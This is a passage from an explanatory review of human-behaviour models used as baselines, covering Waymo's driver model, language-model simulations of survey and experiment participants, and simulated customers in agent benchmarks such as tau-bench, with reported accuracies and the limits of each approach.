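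If the benchmark driver brakes later than an attentive person would, some preventable crashes look unavoidable and a dangerous system could pass. If it brakes too early, a system could fail for not avoiding a crash that no person could have avoided. An impact penalty computed from these models would have the same two errors.

### Waymo as its own examiner

Waymo built both the car and the human model, ran the comparison and announced the result, which is a conflict of interest even if every calculation is correct. It also gave a single speed, without a range or the assumptions behind it. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who now heads a robotics center at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should release the video so people could see what the girl was doing before she emerged. Labor leaders also criticized the company, and Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System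 Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports calls to suspend its service.

Waymo's main defense is that its model has passed peer review and sets a higher standard than the average driver. Waymo also says NIEON is only one of several comparisons it uses to decide whether software is ready. The company has gone further with ReD by releasing research code under a non-commercial license. It is working with regulators and standards organizations to agree on how to use such models.

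These are improvements, but peer review of a method doesn't cover a particular simulation run days after a crash. The released code lets outside researchers test ReD in new scenarios, but recalculating the 14 mph figure would also require the car's recordings. Independent reviewers may also be hard to find in such a small field. Arkady Zgonnikov, for example, is an author of both the active-inference model and the 2026 review of similar models.

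The NTSB is in a better position to check because it has video from the car and from a school security camera. As of September 2026, it had not announced a probable cause. NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed its investigation either. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, but that query concerns how they behave around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

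## Language models that answer as survey and experiment participants

A language model can answer questions about almost anything, unlike Waymo's model drivers, which can only simulate driving. A designer could use the same language model to forecast what a resident will eat for supper, which route a commuter will take and how a viewer will react to a new feed. Researchers have tested such forecasts mostly with surveys and experiments. Experiments are especially useful because the control group shows what comparable people did without the treatment.

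### How a language model stands for a person

A language model returns probabilities for the next piece of text. If the prompt describes a person and asks a question with a list of possible answers, the probabilities of those answers are the forecast:

P(answer | description of the person, question)

The description can be a few demographic facts, the person's answers to hundreds of other questions, or the transcript of a long interview. Unlike adding a description, *fine-tuning* changes the model itself by training it further on records of what people chose, much as in behavioral cloning.

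To simulate an experiment, researchers run each prompt twice, once with the treatment (for example, a message about climate change) and once without it. With N simulated people, the effect is

simulated effect = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ŷᵢ(treatment) − ŷᵢ(control)]

where ŷᵢ is simulated person i's answer. Each simulated person can be in both groups, which is impossible for a real one. But changing the prompt can change more than the researchers intend. If one prompt gives the price of a bus ticket as $2 and the other as $6, the model may take the higher price to mean a longer trip, and some of the difference in answers will then come from the imagined trip.

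### The average, the spread and the individual

Suppose five employees cycle to work on 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 days a week, and three models try to predict this:

| | Predictions for the five people | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with real people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1.4 | – |
| Model A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | none |
| Model B | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.4 | −1 |
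| Model C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |

Model A would be good enough to forecast the number of bicycles in the rack, but not the number of people who never cycle. Model B gets both numbers right but is wrong about four of the five people. Model C ranks everyone correctly but predicts one day too many for each person. A good score on one of these targets is therefore weak evidence of a good score on the others, and the studies below differ in which targets they measure.

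### Interviews with a thousand people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

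People's second answers to the survey matched their first 79.5% of the time. The original version of the study reported that simulations based on the interviews were 85% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. In 2026 the team repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given the person's interview and other survey answers, it chose the person's exact answer 72.8% of the time, or 92% as often as people repeated their own answers.

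Dividing accuracy by participants' own consistency makes weak models look good, though. Predicting the sample's most common answer to each question for everybody would have been right 59.3% of the time, or 75% after the division. Simulations given only demographic facts were right 60.4% of the time before the division, which is barely better. The best prompt closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and the participants' own consistency.

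A model's accuracy can also exceed that consistency. If somebody says yes to a question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, but a model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time.

Richer descriptions improved the results on all three targets:

| Survey questions | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | Participants |
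| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap between simulated and real means, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread relative to real spread | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Person's exact answer | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |

Much of the interview was unnecessary. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy with the interview alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, reached 72.6%, but they had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question they were predicting. The language model could do about as well on a question nobody in the study had answered. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% with the full descriptions. With demographics alone, the fine-tuned model reached only 62.2%.

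The simulations did much worse on the games, which involved choices such as how much money to share with somebody else. Park and colleagues put these choices on a scale from 0 to 1. With the full description, the simulated choices were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographics alone and 0.28 for predicting the sample's average for everyone. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Simulated players also stayed closer than real ones to the choices that earn the most money, and interviews didn't reduce this. The fine-tuned model had a lower error, 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everybody the same answer, as model A did.

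A baseline usually has to predict what people do, so the games are the more relevant test, and the interviews didn't help in the games. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, but they had designed the study and collected the data before then.

### Digital twins and their originals

*Digital twins* are simulations of particular people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested them on a much wider range of subjects. Each twin's prompt contained one person's answers to more than 500 questions, including personality tests, reasoning problems and economic choices. The researchers then ran 19 new studies, in which 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. Most of the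 twins ran on GPT-4.1.

The twins did best on group averages. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average, about the error expected from asking eight to ten people at random. The difference wasn't statistically significant for 59 of the 164 outcomes. This accuracy may be enough for a first impression of what a group thinks.

On the other two targets, the twins did badly. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The correlation between people and their own twins averaged 0.20, so a twin who answered higher than other twins was only slightly more likely to have an original who answered higher than other people. The twins' answers differed from their originals' by an average of 25% of the scale, compared with 27% for answers from a prompt with no information about the person and 37% for random answers.

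Simulations can also have a small average error and still fail to tell people apart. In one study about feeling a lack of control, simulations given only demographic facts were off by an average of 11% of the scale, but their correlation with the real answers was 0.11. With the full description, the correlation rose to 0.56, while the error fell only to 9%.

The twins' answers were also closer to those from the prompt with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues found the reverse with Claude Opus 5.5, whose best simulations matched the person they simulated 73% of the time and the generic answers 64% of the time. The newer model may explain some of this difference, but Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better than GPT-4.1. The choice of questions probably matters at least as much,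 because Park and colleagues predicted survey answers from other answers in the same survey, while the twins were used to predict reactions to new material.

### Whole populations

Some simulators predict only how a group's answers divide among the options. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that runs on a laptop. On survey questions it hadn't trained on, its error was about 4.5%, meaning that this share of respondents would have had to change their answers for the real and simulated distributions to match. Using the national figure for every group gave an error of only 5.6%, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing what the country as a whole thinks, and much less from knowing how groups within it differ. On a separate set of new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3%, against 4.7% for the specialized simulator.

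*SimBench* (2025) tested how well 45 language models could simulate group responses from 20 datasets. Larger models did better, but even the best had limited ability, and models did worse when asked to represent a specific demographic group. The benchmark also found that the training that turns a language model into a well-behaved assistant conflicts with simulating diverse opinions. Pew Research Center, which runs large opinion polls, notes that studies have found that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

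### Centaur

Centaur is a language model fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues described it in *Centaur* (2024; revised version in *Nature*, 2025). They fine-tuned Meta's Llama on Psych-101, a dataset of written transcripts from 160 experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The transcripts cover tasks such as gambling, memory and learning, and include each person's instructions, choices and feedback in order.

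Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't trained on better than Llama did and, in almost every experiment, better than models that psychologists had designed for that kind of task. On average, its cross-entropy was 0.14 lower than Llama's and 0.13 lower than the specialized models', so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's actual choices was about 15% and 14% higher, respectively. It also predicted choices better than Llama when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task or added an option, and in logical reasoning problems, which weren't in its training data.

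These results show that one model can cover many tasks, but most of them are for next-action prediction, not rollouts.

Critics have objected mainly to the claim that Centaur models the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them, so fitting Psych-101 isn't evidence of human-like thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that doesn't.

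This seems right, but an impact penalty only needs a simulated resident to make the same choices as a real one, even if it reaches them differently. The tests with changed tasks also show that Centaur learned more than the regularities of particular experiments. The criticism matters more when the AI system creates a situation unlike anything in the training data, because a model without the right mechanism may not respond as people would. In a small test of this kind, Peng and colleagues built digital twins on Centaur, which did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1. The researchers caution that Centaur's older Llama base model or the way they formatted the questions could be responsible.

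Researchers can also fine-tune models to predict how people respond in experiments with treatments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies outside the training set, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the real distribution of answers than before fine-tuning.

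### Predicting the results of randomized experiments

Randomized experiments assign many people to different conditions by chance. An early study, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), compared forecasts for one such experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

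A much larger test covered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated the answers of many different participants, and the researchers compared those answers across conditions to predict each effect. The working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects. The *Nature* version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It found GPT-4 about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, though GPT-4 consistently overestimated effect sizes. In 15 very large studies that each compared many treatments, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

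Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalyzed 156 comparisons from the same 70-experiment archive, asking whether GPT-4 did better than predicting no effect every time. They counted a prediction as a match if

|error| + 1.645 · SE < 0.20

where SE is the standard error of the difference between prediction and result, and everything is in standard deviations. Suppose the real effect is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. A prediction of zero then gives 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, so it counts as a match although it treats the intervention as useless.

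By this test, GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 results, while a constant prediction of zero matched 72. The zero prediction also matched 42 of GPT-4's 58. The other 16 are the best evidence that GPT-4 was responding to the treatments, because a simulator that ignored them would have produced only one or two such matches by chance.

Most of GPT-4's error was in the size of its predictions. Its mean squared error was only 10% lower than that of predicting zero, but 66% lower when Shao and colleagues multiplied all its predictions by a factor fitted to the other experiments. Hut and Masoero corrected their simulated shoppers in a similar way. Such a correction requires past experiments in which the model made the same kind of mistake.

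Newer models still misjudge effect sizes, and not always in the same direction. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 overestimated effects by a median factor of 8.2 when given demographic descriptions and 4.9 when given interviews and survey answers. Some of the overestimate arises because simulated answers vary too little, since the researchers divided each difference in means by the standard deviation. If the simulated standard deviation is only 70% of the real one, the effect looks 43% too large even when the difference in means is right. That would explain only a small part of a factor of 8.2.

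Shao and colleagues found the opposite with Claude Sonnet 5.5. They simulated two experiments in which participants learned how many people in their country support action on climate change. This information changed real participants' beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations, but simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065. The model matched three of the four effects on people's intentions that the researchers had chosen in advance, but predicting no change would have matched all four.

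Language models have even more trouble reproducing effects that depend on the circumstances. *The AI interviewer* cites Cui and colleagues' replication of 154 psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The kitchen robot would face an interaction if hiding the pan affected the resident's behavior only on evenings when the resident was in a hurry.

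### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A designer with no experimental results to check against might choose the human model whose answers look most like real ones. Li and Ji (2026) tested this approach in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using a study of 59,508 people in 62 countries that compared 11 ways of encouraging people to care about the climate and act on it. They used three small, older language models to simulate each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to do something to help the environment.

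When predicting individual answers, the language models did almost as well as simple regressions trained on real participants' data. The models were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, and the regressions by 23 to 24. When predicting treatment effects, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4.

The researchers then tried to improve the prompts using only data from the control group, which is all a designer would have before running an experiment. Adding examples of how similar people had answered gave the most accurate individual answers for all three models, so a designer judging prompts by that measure would have chosen this one. But it made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine cases. For environmental action, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8 points to 44. A prompt that led the models to reason from a person's values improved the estimated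 effects in eight of nine cases, though it didn't consistently improve individual answers.

The models did worst on action, partly because they linked it too closely to belief. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among simulated ones, and the prompt about values raised the simulated figure to 0.75. Telling the models that behavior changes less than attitudes improved the results for one treatment, made little difference for another and made them much worse for the third.

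### Asking for the effect itself

Some researchers skip the simulated participants and ask the model how large the effect will be. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the published plans of economic studies and asked for the results as numbers. Nearly all the studies were randomized trials, and each model forecast only papers that came out after its knowledge cutoff. For papers released since May 2026, the mean squared errors, in squared standard deviations, were:

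| Forecast | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Always zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its forecasts were only slightly too large, with a slope of 0.86 between forecasts and results, where 1 would be perfect. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard an effect was to predict.

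This is encouraging for impact penalties, which need to measure the change an action causes. But the questions were about average effects in studies with detailed written plans, and Vivalt found that longer plans tended to produce better forecasts. An AI system acting in a household or an office would have to describe each situation itself.

### When the model has already read the answer

Language models train on published text, which may include the results of the studies used to test them. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins showed a strong *default effect*, a preference for whichever option is preselected, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed experiment on the same effect. This suggests that the twins reproduced the classic result because the model's training text included it.

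Opinion polls may have the same problem. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a simulated poll came within about two percentage points of a real one on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The survey firm Verasight, which published the report, has a commercial interest in human respondents. The newer questions may also be harder to predict.

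Leakage doesn't explain all the successes. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions still correlated strongly with the results of experiments that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures of each result, asked the models to report any they recalled, and then removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones the models had forecast best. The models' forecasts for the rest still beat the average of the other papers. A model can also identify a study without having memorized its results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified one of Shao and colleagues' two experiments in all 20 attempts, but couldn't reproduce the figure that participants had been shown.

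Leakage makes the tests too easy but doesn't improve the baseline for an impact penalty. The baseline describes what people would have done, and training data can't contain events that never happened.

### Trainees who never enrolled

The term "digital twin" also covers models that don't use language at all. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) used decision trees to predict what participants in US job training programs would have earned without them. The researchers trained the trees on tax records of people who hadn't enrolled, using their work histories, industries, demographics and neighborhoods. The estimated effect of a program was the difference between participants' real and predicted earnings. The predicted earnings are an inaction baseline for a training program rather than an AI system.

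The team compared its estimates with the results of 37 randomized trials and found errors about as small as the trials' own and 60% smaller than those of the simpler statistical models in earlier studies. The data were exceptional, covering 105,216 trainees and 327 million adults, and the tax records contain past earnings, on which future earnings depend heavily.

Chetty and colleagues allowed for bias in their model. For example, motivated people may be more likely to enroll, and tax records don't show motivation. The researchers therefore used the trials to measure how far off the model's estimates usually were, and applied that margin of error to programs without a trial. The designer of an impact penalty could likewise run randomized tests of some of the AI system's actions and use the forecast errors to judge the forecasts for the rest. But the trials, like the coin tosses in the kitchen,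 check only average effects.

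## Language models that play the customer in a conversation

In a conversation, unlike in a typical survey, each reply changes what the other side says next, so a simulator's mistake can affect everything that follows. Researchers have studied this mostly in customer service, where developers test AI agents on simulated customers because real people are slower and more expensive.

### A service desk with a simulated customer

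*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent being tested is a language model with a written company policy and commands for reading and changing a database of customers and orders. A second language model plays the customer, using instructions the agent can't see. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and "very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts.

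A conversation runs as follows:

1. The customer model reads its instructions and the conversation so far, and writes a message.
2. The agent looks things up, changes the database or asks a question, and then replies.
3. The customer model reads the reply and writes again, until it decides to stop.
4. A program gives the agent 1 point if the final database matches the only correct one and the agent mentioned the required facts, and 0 otherwise.

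Yao and colleagues model the customer as a stochastic transition function that takes the conversation so far and the agent's latest message and returns the customer's reply. The resident was part of the kitchen's transition function in the same way. Changing the customer model therefore changes the agent's environment, even if the agent, the shop and the task stay the same.

The instructions specify what the customer wants, which is much of what the model would otherwise have to forecast. The model only has to behave as a person with those wishes would.

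### 451 people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people in the United States played the customer in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups each covered every task, so the researchers could also compare people with one another. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

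Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- *Communication style*: how long, polite and repetitive the customer's messages are.
- *Information pattern*: how much the customer tells the agent, and how early.
- *Clarification*: how often the customer asks questions or sounds unsure or certain.
- *Error reaction*: how often the customer sounds frustrated, accuses the agent or changes plan.
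- *Outcome calibration*: how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its rate with people, on tasks of similar difficulty.
- *Evaluation*: how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

The first four scores rely on word lists and text patterns. For each feature, such as the share of polite messages, the researchers compute a Dice score from the model's value M and the human value H:

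Dice = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its Dice score for politeness is 100 · 2 · 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6. The score depends on the ratio of the two percentages, so even a small gap can lower it a lot when the behavior is rare. For example, the model UserLM-8B scored only 17 for words of certainty, which it used in 10.6% of its messages and people used in 1.0% of theirs, a gap of under ten percentage points.

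| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Outcomes | Evaluation | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
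| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. Most models were furthest from people in style and much closer in outcomes. GPT-4o's outcomes matched those of the human groups almost as well as the groups matched one another, although it wrote very differently from people. The behavior scores compare averages over many conversations, so they don't show whether a simulated customer acts like the particular person who had the same task.

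### Polite, complete and patient

In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight. Overall, 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

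Simulators also tend to give the agent everything at once, including names, email addresses and order numbers it hasn't asked for. The agent then gets little practice at finding out what the customer needs.

When something goes wrong, people are blunter than simulated customers. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation, and the human customer only repeated that it was wrong. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized, asked for help finding the right one, and had the agent add three bags to another trip in the meantime. It used phrases that signal a change of plan in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. The researchers counted these phrases in all messages and didn't check that each one followed an error by the agent.

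### Why the agent looked better than it was

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who cooperate, explain everything and never lose patience.

Role-playing may account for part of the gap. A participant reads the customer's wishes in a side panel and can misread or forget them, whereas a real customer with a broken air purifier knows what they want. The score is also crude. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench counted as failures had succeeded, and *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, notes that some of the original tasks are still unsolvable or have no single right answer.

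More capable models weren't reliably better simulators, probably because developers train these models to be helpful assistants, and a good assistant is clearer and more patient than most customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an index of 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored below the small, older Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's models were the exception, since their index generally rose with capability.

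Telling the model to act more like a person didn't solve this. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But it became too uncertain, and its index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Customers in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first tested how much the choice of simulator matters on all 115 shop tasks, without people. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between two tests could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

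To compare the simulator with people, the researchers had GPT-4o play every customer five times, then chose three tasks at each simulated success rate from 0% to 100%. Across these levels, the agent's success rate with Americans differed from the simulated rate by an average of 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

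The direction of the error at the extremes follows partly from how the researchers sorted the tasks. Success rates can't fall below 0%, so simulated success on the hardest tasks could only be too low or exactly right. Chance adds to the underestimate, because an agent that would complete a task with the simulator 30% of the time in the long run still has a 17% probability (0.7⁵) of failing it five times in a row. The overestimate at 60% is better evidence against the simulator because the human rate there could have been higher or lower.

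The simulator also represented some people worse than others. Its average error was 11.7 points for white Americans who speak Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with the second group, compared with 50.6% with the first. Among younger participants, the error was as large for Indians as for Black Americans. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for both groups but increased it for speakers of Standard American English.

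### Where the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues report that simulators make agents look too successful, while Seshadri and colleagues report errors in both directions. These results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues average over all tasks, while Seshadri and colleagues compare tasks of different difficulty. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, agents' average success rate was also higher with simulated users than with American users, 50.0% compared with 45.2%.

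GPT-4o's outcomes seem much better calibrated in the first study, with an average error of 9.6 points instead of 15.1. But the studies used different agents and tasks, and Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by the average result of all 31 simulators, which makes it less likely that a task landed in the hardest group because one simulator happened to produce poor results.

The studies also differ on message length. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and real customers wrote messages of about the same length. They had removed personality descriptions from the instructions and given everyone the same opening sentence, which probably made people and simulators more alike. Both studies found simulated customers far too polite.

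Neither study covers recent models. Seshadri and colleagues compared people only with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the newest simulators in the other study were from the GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generation.

### Tests of newer simulators

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven models as the customer, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, so it still depends heavily on which model plays the customer.

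They checked whether each simulator followed its instructions, but did not compare it with people. Almost a quarter of the successful conversations contained a violation. The most common was giving information before the agent asked for it. This lowered the success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call. Another violation occurred in a phone-support task where the customer also has tools. One simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

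Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested user simulators in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), using 351 real sessions in which people built things such as games and web apps with an AI agent. Their own simulator, running on Claude Sonnet 5, scored 70 out of 100 overall, and an older design running on GPT-5-mini scored 69. The newer simulator matched users' general behavior better, but the older one ranked nine agents closer to the order implied by real users' reactions.

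They also examined the tests themselves by building simulators with ten deliberate faults, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal. Three earlier sets of measures each caught only five or six of the faults. One fault, cutting conversations short, improved some of the researchers' own scores. Their normal simulator talked for longer than real users, so a designer who checked only the average length would have preferred the faulty version.

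### Models trained on users' messages

If training as an assistant is the problem, one remedy is to train a model as a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this with about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The method is behavioral cloning with text as the action. Each training example contains a short summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far, and the model predicts the user's next message or the end of the conversation.

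The result, UserLM-8B, predicted users' words much better than models from other teams. On conversations from a different dataset, its *perplexity* (the exponential of its cross-entropy per token) was 7.4, compared with 20.8 for the best of those other models. It was also far better than GPT-4o at recognizing when a real user had ended the conversation, with an F1 of 64% compared with 1%.

When UserLM-8B played the user in coding and math tasks, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score a more realistic estimate. But no people did these tasks for comparison, and UserLM-8B added demands of its own and left out more of the required information than the other simulators did. The score could therefore have fallen because the simulated user was confused rather than because it was realistic.

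On τ-bench, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found UserLM-8B less humanlike than most ordinary models, with an index of 62.0. It gave almost twice as many names, codes and other identifiers per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Its training conversations had only short summaries of what the user wanted, so τ-bench's detailed instructions were probably unfamiliar. As with the Overcooked and Minecraft clones, a good score on predicting the next step didn't guarantee a good rollout.

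In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate more than a user's surface style. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to describe a user's likely beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and way of communicating before it writes the user's reply. Another language model rewards descriptions and replies that agree with what the real user wrote. Across six collections of reviews, comments, emails and chats, this improved the match by 16.3% on average over the best alternative, but the score was still low, at 13.2 out of 100.

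In a further test, 111 people replied to a Reddit post and then compared their reply with three simulated ones. They judged HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own in 41.4% of cases, compared with about a third expected by chance. However, most of these tests involve a single reply. On τ-bench, the HumanLM version trained on Reddit opinions had an index of 46.9, the lowest of all 31 simulators.

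Later attempts haven't clearly done better. MIMESIS-9B, a simulator from October 2026 trained for conversations with agents, scored 51 out of 100 in the test by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, coming last of six. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) trains simulated customers for service calls, but evaluates them partly on the same criteria used to reward them in training. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) checked its automated judge against human labels. The judge and the labelers agreed on which of two simulations was more faithful in 80.5% of close cases and 97.4% of clear ones. This supports the judge's reliability, though the labelers weren't the users being simulated.

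### Customers who can say no

All the τ-bench customers are instructed to want something from the shop. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied people who were free to lose interest. The data were 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their child. The customer paid in 793 of these conversations.

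Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to a certain point and asked for the customer's next message. Another language model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. The simulated messages were 0.09 steps closer to buying than the real ones for customers who later paid, and 0.40 steps closer for those who didn't. Non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but 13.5% of the simulated ones. For example, the simulated version of a parent asked about the price when the real parent had written that they were busy.

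Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested removed almost all of the average error, but made its simulations of eventual buyers too reluctant. The difference between the errors for buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, because the simulator refused more often overall without getting better at predicting which customers would refuse.

The error also depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a neutral question, 3.5% of real customers and 4.7% of simulated ones seemed to be considering a purchase. After a sales pitch, the figures were 45.3% and 75.2%. The pitch therefore appears to add 42 percentage points with real customers and 71 with simulated ones. The agent chose when to pitch, so neither difference cleanly measures the pitch's effect, but estimating what customers would have done without the pitch would require this same comparison.

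### What happens over a longer conversation

Chen measured one message at a time and always returned the simulator to the real conversation. In a rollout, the errors could compound. If every resisting message ended the conversation and the rates for non-buyers stayed constant, 24% of the real non-buyers would still be talking after five messages, compared with 48% of the simulated ones. After ten, it would be 6% and 23%. The simulated group still talking would be twice as large as the real one after five messages and four times as large after ten, even though the error per message stayed the same.

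In practice, the error per message could also grow, because errors compound. When a simulated parent asks about the price, the reply is about the price, and the simulator then uses both messages as evidence of who the customer is. Chen expects this compounding but didn't measure it.

In an example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a real user wanted to start a YouTube channel and chose alternate history as its subject. The simulated user, starting from the same request, chose internet mysteries. It then picked a name, logo and banner to match, and each choice was sensible given the one before. By the fifth message, the two users were working on different channels. The simulation still got the highest possible score on two older measures of how well it kept to its goal.

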